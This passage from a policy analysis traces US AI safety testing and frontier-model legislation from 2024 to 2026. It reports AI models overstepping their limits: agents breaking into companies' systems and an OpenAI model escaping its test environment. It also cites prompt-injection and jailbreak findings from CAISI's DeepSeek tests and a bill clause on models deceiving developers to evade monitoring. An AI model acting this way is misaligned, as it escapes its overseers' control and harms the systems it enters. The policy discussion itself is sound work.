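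The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute the following month and placed it in NIST. The institute could not compel developers to provide models, but Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency and left out other frontier developers.

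The institute published some results anyway. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart reported on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests measured what the models could do in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, but did not measure bias.

### Why Congress didn't make the institute permanent in 2024

Donald Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order, so the institute's supporters wanted to protect the institute by statute before he took office. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported that members of both parties in both chambers were optimistic, and that one option was to attach the measure to the defense bill.

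*FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, compares the two main bills. The House bill would have created a center to advance the measurement of AI's "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety", and it authorized $10 million for one year. The Senate bill, by Maria Cantwell and Todd Young, described tests in more detail, including tests for offensive hacking and for help with pandemics or biological weapons. It also kept companies' confidential information from the public. An amendment excluded China from the international alliances the bill called for until China complied with its trade commitments.

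Both bills let companies decide whether to participate. The Future of Life Institute also complained that the bills described testing too indirectly, with verbs such as "supporting" and "coordinating", and said the office needed the capacity to run tests itself.

The House bill passed its committee in September 2024. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and AI safety groups among its supporters, so its failure is hard to attribute to industry opposition. Axios (2024) attributed the failure of several such measures to a few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz, the incoming chair of the Commerce Committee. Cruz regarded the bills as an extension of Biden's regulatory approach. At the markup, he had proposed replacing the Senate bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything like it, but no other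 senator supported him.

Young said he would reintroduce the bill and was "happy to call it something else", which suggests he thought the institute's association with Biden was part of the problem.

The fiscal 2025 NDAA passed without the institute but included the NSA's AI Security Center. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) described the law's AI provisions as the first and probably the only ones of that Congress, and found that they mostly promoted the military's use of AI. The Center for AI Policy, which had endorsed the House bill, welcomed the security center in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. It thought the law mainly prepared the country for an enemy's use of AI, and asked that the next defense bill also deal with the risks of "malfunctioning AI".

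### A new name and different priorities

Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The reporting duty ended with it, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have required regular reports. The institute survived because the department was free to keep it.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as FedScoop reported. Lutnick told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI, and to defend American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also told it to check whether Chinese models agree with the Communist Party's positions. The same plan gave CAISI a supporting role in a Pentagon research program on understanding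 and controlling AI systems, so its work still included loss of control.

CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models that September. It found that agents built on one of them were 12 times as likely as the American models it tested to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI published a second evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on May 1, 2026.

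These safety findings are useful to any business choosing a model. They were fairly easy to obtain because DeepSeek releases its weights, so anyone can test its models without the company's permission. CAISI depends on the developer for access to an unreleased American model.

| Risk | AI Safety Institute, to January 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tested | Tested |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Biology tested | Named priority |
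| Foreign models | No published tests | DeepSeek's models tested publicly |
| Loss of control | Named in Biden's order, tested only indirectly | Supporting role in research |
| Bias | Not in the published model tests | Political slant of Chinese models tested |
| Wider social harm | Guidance on AI-generated content | Not a priority |

The published tests narrowed less than the new name suggests. The Safety Institute had already concentrated on weapons and hacking, and CAISI added tests of foreign models. The change had a larger effect on what the office might test later. The Safety Institute could have added tests for manipulation or discrimination without explaining why they belonged there, while CAISI would first need to connect them to national security.

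### The NSA becomes the judge of hacking ability

In the spring of 2026, officials became worried about how well new models could hack, especially Anthropic's Mythos. Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has three main elements:

- a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities
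- a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", with the director of the NSA deciding which models qualify
- a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners

The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge, and they only have to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Even this requirement was added late, as a May draft did not include the Commerce secretary in the consultations, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm that compared the draft with the signed order. The draft also allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14 days.

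This is a fairly clear example of testing moving to defense. CAISI was already evaluating models' cyber abilities, and some officials thought the order gave its work to a new group, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Committee jurisdiction can't explain the move, because a president doesn't need a committee's consent to write an order. Securitization explains it better, but so does the simpler fact that the NSA has more hackers than NIST. The Journal also described the order as a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross in a contest inside the administration. The immediate fear was of what criminals or spies might do with an American model, rather than that China would overtake the United States.

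Ten days later the administration showed that its approach was less voluntary than the order implied. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes a letter in which the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get an export license before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Someone had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards that could expose their hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off everywhere. The department lifted the restriction on June 30.

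That was probably the government's strongest action of the year against a model on safety grounds, and officials used a power meant for controlling exports. It came close to what the Copenhagen School calls an exceptional measure. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called the episode chaotic and argued that the administration's cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight. Developers can learn little from such a case about which safeguards would suffice next time.

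### What the public stopped seeing

On June 9 the Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government.

One of the first objections came from Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican who had also written the 2024 amendment excluding China from AI alliances. In a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, he asked them to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had helped American companies avoid unsafe Chinese platforms, and that open findings help the whole research community. Rivalry with China can therefore be a reason for publication as well as for secrecy. Here, secrecy damaged one of CAISI's few efforts aimed specifically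 at China.

The public could see even less of the new tests. On August 3 a White House official announced that the administration had settled the details of voluntary tests of AI models' hacking ability, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI had broken into other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Members of Congress attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). The administration had still not published the framework on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

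There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If hacking test questions become public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well without having the ability. Detailed results could also show criminals which model to use. These reasons don't apply to the rules of the process, such as who may take part, how long a review lasts and what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. Large companies could prepare for rules that their smaller competitors hadn't seen.

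Keeping even the rules secret fits the secrecy prediction. Industry lobbying is a weaker explanation for the pause in CAISI's reports, because OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the news broke.

Secrecy also affected testing abroad. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers until it could make sure that American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Britain also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, in February 2025. The institute went on publishing research, including work on loss of control, so a security mission doesn't have to end publication. The British institute also has about eight times as much money as the American one.

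Some civilian testing continued in the United States. In July, NIST opened a separate program to grade models' performance in selected areas, using data that developers can't get elsewhere, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). In October, the company Scale published a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, developed in partnership with the center (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Publishing the test lets others use it but doesn't show how a particular model performed.

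### The center in late 2026

By then CAISI had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September Trump had announced that the government would call AI "superintelligence", backed self-regulation by the industry and promised to keep the lead over China (IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026)).

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8, describes a struggling office. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would soften findings to suit the industry. Others thought being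 closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

Both are plausible, but informal reporting may leave no record of what the White House changed in the center's findings. If a formal rule let the White House review them, Congress could ask to see the changes.

### The House bill to make the center permanent

On June 18, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act. Its cosponsors included Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week later. Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, lists that vote as the bill's latest action.

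The bill is closely related to the 2024 House bill. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version prepared for the committee's vote, keeps the heading "Artificial Intelligence Advancement and Reliability" for its main section and adds a section with the same number to the same 2020 law. Because the two bills are so similar, comparing them provides unusually good evidence of how a security framing changes a bill's text.

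| Feature | House bill, 2024 | House bill, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety | Measure AI risks, including those to national and economic security, and support US leadership |
| Do companies have to take part? | No | No |
| Can the center regulate? | No | No |
| Can governments use a company's information to regulate it? | No | No |
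| Money authorized | $10 million for fiscal 2025 | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027–2032 |
| Expires | After six years | After five years |

The official purpose of the 2024 bill was to continue American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI. The purpose in the 2026 version still includes leadership but omits those three qualities. The center's powers hardly changed, though, because the 2024 bill had already given it no way to compel a company. The security framing therefore did not cause that weakness.

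The 2026 bill is more specific about the center's work. The director must evaluate models from both the United States and foreign adversaries and set up a process for companies to volunteer for classified or unclassified tests. The bill names cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also gives the director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and the power to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would be a large gain for a civilian office that the June order had reduced to a consulting role.

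The bill's publication provisions are much weaker than they could be. The director "may" publish an evaluation, which gives the center a legal basis for publishing but would not stop an administration from ordering another pause. Information that a company provides can become public only if the company consents. Publishing test results for an unreleased American model would probably require that consent too, since the company has to supply the model. The center could test a Chinese model with public weights and publish the results without anyone's consent. It could therefore publish unfavorable results about Chinese models much more easily than about American ones, even though Americans use both.

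This asymmetry fits the prediction that measures aimed at a rival do better than those aimed at domestic developers. But the Senate's 2024 bill had a similar confidentiality clause when its institute was still named for safety. Companies are unlikely to volunteer information that competitors and regulators can read, so voluntary testing seems to produce such secrecy whatever its stated purpose.

The committee also passed companion bills that deal with safety more openly. One would have NIST run a voluntary program to collect reports of AI flaws, failures and security incidents, according to the House Science Committee. Obernolte has put independent audits and transparency reports for large developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

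The bill's sponsors agree that it doesn't provide enough money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026. Obernolte called the $20 million a year in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Babin also supported an increase but didn't want the amount to endanger the bill. Obernolte withdrew another amendment that would have lifted the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, FedScoop reported.

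At $20 million, the center would have about a quarter of the British institute's budget, and only if Congress also appropriated the money. Congress might not, judging by what happened to NIST's targets under the CHIPS and Science Act.

The 2024 bill also got through the House committee and then failed because of opposition in the Senate, so the unanimous vote doesn't show that the word "security" solved that political problem. A better test would come if the 2026 bill reached Cruz's committee. Cruz might find it easier to accept an office that the Trump administration had named and used, and the bill repeats that the center cannot regulate anyone.

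### A mandatory review by the NSA

On September 18, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make testing mandatory. According to Mills, developers of the most powerful models would have to give the NSA full access before release, so that it could check whether a model would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

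The bill conflicts with Trump's order, which rules out any mandatory review before release. It would also close the main gaps that the Congressional Research Service identified in the voluntary system, where a major developer can decline to take part or allow too little time for testing. The bill's strength depends on what the NSA could do after a bad result. Power to hold up the release would create something close to a license, but if the agency could only tell a company that its model was dangerous, the bill would in effect just require companies to consult it.

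Romney's 2024 bill would have given a similar review to the Commerce Department. The difference suggests where supporters of mandatory testing now expect to find votes, although the bills have different sponsors and come from different chambers, so this isn't a case of one clause moving to defense. Gottheimer also introduced a companion bill to keep Chinese open-weight models off federal systems, which puts the testing duty in a package against China. Under the second prediction, a binding duty on American developers should end up weaker in such a package, so the bill will be worth following if it advances. It had not reached a floor vote when Mills wrote on September 20.

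### Was survival worth the narrower job?

The best argument for the change of purpose is that the office might not have survived without it. Trump repealed the order behind the institute on his first day, and the incoming chair of the Senate committee responsible for the institute disliked it. Nobody can know what would have happened otherwise, but the office might well have survived in some form. Young had offered to change its name six months before Lutnick did, and companies that wanted the government to test their models had reason to defend the office under any name.

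Giving testers access to secret knowledge is a more certain benefit. To judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, a tester has to know what does work, and the people who know may not be able to tell a civilian scientist without a clearance. The NSA also knows of software weaknesses that no public test includes. For this work, a classified process is probably better than anything the Safety Institute could have built alone.

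National security testing is less suited to problems that come from the model itself. The tests announced in August measure how well a model can hack. The incidents that preceded them raised a different question, whether a model will break into a system that nobody meant it to attack. Hacking skill doesn't answer that question, because a weaker model might do this more often than a very capable one. Testing for it means watching how a model behaves when an easy but forbidden route would finish its task, and neither Trump's order nor the House bill names this behavior as a risk to measure.

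The House bill would still allow testing for loss of control. The center would write its own definition of the AI systems it covers, based on capabilities with "national or economic security implications", and a model that escapes its operators' control surely has such implications. A later director could read the definition more narrowly. Congress could prevent that by adding loss of control to the bill's list of risks, as Schiff and Banks did in their antitrust exemption.

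## Is the rival threat used to pass transparency rules or to block them?

Congress has never required AI developers to publish how they manage the dangers of their models, but California and New York have. Much of the federal debate since 2025 has therefore been about preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China catch up. But some supporters of a federal transparency law cite the rivalry too, arguing that the country needs safeguards to stay ahead.

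### Three attempts to block state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate, where he tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. He and other supporters said that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back in the race with China. Opponents in both parties mostly talked about domestic concerns, such as children, artists and states' right to protect consumers. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it because she thought it did too little to protect children and artists. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium.

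The opposition was less solid than that vote suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove the clause once the compromise had collapsed. The moratorium also covered far more than the dangers of frontier models, so its defeat doesn't show that senators wanted developers to publish anything. The defeat did remove an obstacle to two transparency bills, one that New York's legislature had passed in June and another that California's was still considering.

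In November, President Trump asked Congress to put a single federal standard in the fiscal 2026 NDAA or pass it separately, and warned that China would otherwise easily catch up. Republican leaders left it out of the defense bill. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in". The same article describes a $150 million lobbying fight over state AI laws, in which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a leading defender of the states.

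Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that described the United States as racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so this one created a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. It singled out Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms for criticism. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, so it left room for some federal transparency even as it attacked state regulation.

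The White House gave a somewhat different reason in a legislative framework in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework would bar states from regulating AI development on the grounds that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. This is an argument about who should make the rules, since foreign policy belongs to the federal government. A legislator could accept it and still want strict federal rules. The warning about losing a race applies to federal rules too, because they can slow companies down as much as state rules can.

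### What California and New York required, and what they gave up

After vetoing a stronger bill in 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those that also have over $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Every covered developer must publish a report with each new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger, and the larger ones must set up an anonymous channel for such reports.

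An earlier version would have required yearly independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them shortly before the final vote. The final version kept the duties to publish and report and the protection for whistleblowers, but it does not require an independent check that what a company publishes is true.

New York weakened its bill more. Early drafts of the RAISE Act, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores, included outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had neither, but it still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments dropped the ban on release and brought most of the text into line with California's. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million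 for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's, and gained an oversight office in its financial regulator.

Neither law passed because of a consensus about a rival threat, so they are useful for comparison. Securitization theory predicts weaker audit requirements in bills meant to compete with China, but these two states deleted audit requirements from bills that no one was promoting as a way to beat China. Industry lobbying is a simpler explanation for those deletions, because audits cost companies more than publishing a document does.

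However, the comparison still partly involves the rivalry, because opponents invoked it. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom comparing the contest over AI to the space race, and asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European arrangements. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Bores as its first target that November and argued that state laws like the RAISE Act would help China win. The deletions alone don't show whether legislators were responding to this argument, the cost of audits or the companies' political money.

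### The federal draft of June 2026

By the spring of 2026 Illinois had also passed a bill on frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) places it in the same few weeks as Trump's order on AI security and the June 4 draft of the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the House bill on CAISI, wrote the draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

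The draft would require large developers to publish risk frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements. In exchange, Congress would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to a document from Trahan's office, the block would cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law that makes developers summarize their training data, and part of another California law on labeling AI content.

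Of the draft's sponsors, Obernolte wanted the United States to keep leading the world in AI, while Trahan spoke of threats to national security, safety and jobs. Critics focused on the draft's effect on state laws. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said it would turn the current floor for those laws into a federal ceiling. Carson had supported the AI Overwatch Act on military grounds, but he now praised state legislators for holding technology companies to account when Congress had not. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

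The House Democratic Commission on AI, from Trahan's own party, also came out against the 269-page draft within hours, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI judged the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but thought it should not pass as written. It said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. It saw the government's abrupt restriction of Anthropic's Fable model that month as proof that officials needed a lawful and open way to handle such dangers.

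### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the frontier rules on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) puts developers into tiers, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

| Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
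| Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish a risk framework, follow it, register and pay for a yearly audit |
| Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident counts only if the model helps with a weapon, commits a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Developers would have to report stolen weights, loss of control, and any case where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Every three months,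 larger developers would also send the government a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which outsiders otherwise have almost no way to learn about.

The 10^26 threshold counts computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training. The Commerce Department official in charge could raise the threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

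Under the bill, an auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, and an independent verification organization judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. Either check would improve on the California and New York laws, and the audit would restore at federal level a requirement that both states gave up.

But verifiers would apply a loose standard, under which precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 50,000 people, which is 50 expected deaths, and its medical uses should save 200 lives. Counting only lives, the model passes, although few people would accept those odds from a chemical plant. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the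 bill also lets companies do this weighing and decide whether to release a risky model, when they have a strong incentive to go ahead. The verifier can recommend changes and must alert the Commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but it can't stop a release itself.

Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which gives a verifier a reason to be lenient. Commerce could revoke a verifier's license if it lost its independence or approved models that turned out to be unsafe, and Congress's audit agency would report on the market every year. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That protection might be necessary to get anyone to do the work, though it removes one of the usual penalties for doing it badly.

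The Commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days under a provisional order and then for renewable 90-day periods. This would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground. If the law had been in force in June, the administration would have had trouble using an export license to restrict Anthropic's models because of such a risk. It could still have given another reason, such as keeping a technology from foreigners, so the clause would only limit improvised action.

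### The price in state law

The bill's preemption is narrower than the draft's but has no end date. States could no longer impose obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. California's law on training data would probably survive, because it isn't about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate the people and businesses that use AI. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue to enforce the rules.

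Timing is a more serious problem, because a bill meant to strengthen transparency could at first suspend much of it. Preemption would begin when the president signed the bill, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and the government would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. Verification would take longer, because the duty to hire a verifier begins a year after Commerce licenses the first one. If the department took 180 days to write the rules and six more months to issue a license, developers would not need a verifier until two years after enactment. The bill sets no delay for the report that accompanies a new model, or for the duty to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

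ARI made this objection, and so did the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. That change would be easy, and the sponsors would probably lose only some industry support by making it.

ARI also warned that loose drafting could block state laws on patient and consumer safety. The text supports that worry in one clause, on incident reporting, which covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to frontier models or catastrophes. A company that builds a medical model could argue that a state may not require it to report dangerous errors, even though the federal law would not require it to report them either.

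The June draft protected whistleblowers, but the July bill does not. The bill lets members of the public report an incident confidentially, but it doesn't forbid an employer to fire someone who does. California's protection may survive, since employees' rights don't fit neatly into any of the three areas. It is unclear why the sponsors dropped the federal version. They may have wanted to avoid a clause on employment that might have sent the bill to another House committee, or they may have expected a separate bill to protect whistleblowers. Rivalry with China is not a convincing explanation, because the bill hardly depends on it.

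### How far the sponsors rely on competition

The FRONTIER Act has no findings section and does not mention China. Nor do the six sponsors' statements in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte put catastrophic risk before global leadership, and Trahan promised to protect the public without slowing the innovation that "keeps America competitive". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, mainly reassured small companies that the rules would not apply to them. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted Congress to act before the technology outpaced it.

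Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, came closest to arguing from the rival threat. She said innovation and guardrails were both necessary to "stay ahead of our adversaries". But her main example was a domestic system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week, and she thought such incidents shouldn't stay "behind closed doors". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and did not appeal to competition.

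In these statements, the sponsors therefore mention competition mostly to reassure people that the rules won't be too burdensome, and they cite the danger from the models to explain why rules are needed. Judged by its text and its sponsors' first statements, the FRONTIER Act is not a rival-threat bill.

Its supporters don't all describe it the same way. TechNet, a lobbying group for technology executives, presented it as a framework for evaluating "national security risks" and gave the same reason for wanting one federal system. That description fits the clauses on weapons and cyberattacks, but it fits the public reports and audits less well, because customers and researchers learn things from them that a security agency could learn in private.

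The escape that Houchin mentioned, in which an OpenAI model reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also led to a proposal to strengthen the bill. In August, Subramanyam asked for new language on containment and a committee markup in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). As introduced, the bill requires developers to report a loss of control and explain how they manage the risks of internal use, but it sets no specific rule for isolating a model during a test. A containment duty would probably meet more resistance because it would regulate what developers do as well as what they disclose. The accident had opened what Kingdon called a policy window without any new Chinese advance.

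### Where the bill stands

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and then the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action through early September. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December, and it will have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January.

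Democrats will control both chambers then. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Half of the bill's sponsors are Democrats, but some of the June draft's strongest opponents were too. A new version might therefore keep the duties and give up some of the preemption. Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

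### Does disclosure do worse when the case is security?

The three texts are similar enough to compare on the six features.

| Feature | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who is covered? | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Broadly the same | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers |
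| Which agency acts? | Emergency services office; attorney general enforces | Office in the financial regulator; attorney general enforces | New under secretary of commerce; federal and state attorneys general enforce |
| Who sees the results? | The public sees frameworks and model reports; officials see incidents | Broadly the same | The public also sees redacted audits and verifiers' reports; officials see incidents |
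| Is there money? | No dedicated source | Charges on large developers | Fees that cover registration only |
| Does it expire? | No | No | No, and neither does its preemption |

On paper, the federal bill has the strongest requirements of the three for what developers must do and publish, but its weak point is funding. Commerce would have to write three sets of rules in 180 days, license verifiers and review every incident report developers submit, yet the bill authorizes no appropriation for this work. NIST's work under the CHIPS and Science Act was underfunded, and this work could be too.

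All three keep individual incident reports from the public. California also lets companies black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's law was not about China, so a national security exception is not good evidence that rivalry with China caused the secrecy.

The FRONTIER Act adds a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the grounds for redaction. A company has a fair reason to hide exactly how it detects someone trying to build a weapon. But those mechanisms are also what an outside researcher would most want to judge, and a company that read the phrase broadly could publish a framework with its central part missing. The under secretary must review a redaction in a verifier's report if a federal official or a participating state attorney general thinks it too broad, but members of the public can't ask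 for that review. Under the bill, material that verifiers give the government is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the secretary can suspend a model for up to 45 days without publishing the order.

Bills justified mainly on security grounds require much less disclosure. The House bill on CAISI lets the center publish its evaluations but doesn't require it to, and the antitrust exemption keeps notices of a delayed release secret. This could simply reflect the kind of information involved, since a test of hacking ability is more sensitive than a company's safety policy.

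Incident reports allow a fairer comparison, because several of the bills cover nearly the same events. California and the FRONTIER Act both require officials to compile a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, while Gillibrand's bill on military AI requires no public count. A bill's purpose therefore seems to affect how much the public learns, although the difference may come from giving the reports to the Pentagon rather than from fear of China. The FRONTIER Act's advantage over Gillibrand's bill is also limited, because its summary would go to Congress and the president, and the bill doesn't require either of them to release it.

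## Should safety advocates argue from the rival threat?

Advocates who want Congress to require model testing have to decide whether to present it as protection against China. Doing so may attract more supporters but leave the public with less information. Environmentalists faced a similar decision around 1990, as did AIDS campaigners in the early 2000s.

### What the argument can gain

A clause with a security rationale can go into the defense bill, which usually passes even when bills on AI safety don't. The security argument can also win over Republicans who distrust regulation. The Heritage Foundation, for example, backed the antitrust exemption alongside groups that campaign for AI safety. And a statute can outlast the officials who wanted it. NIST still maintains the risk framework that Congress ordered in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, while President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less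 than 15 months.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, describing an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." That is an exaggeration, since most China bills fail, including the GAIN AI Act. NIST's framework, the best example of a lasting institution, needed only a mild appeal to American leadership.

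### Lessons from the environment and AIDS

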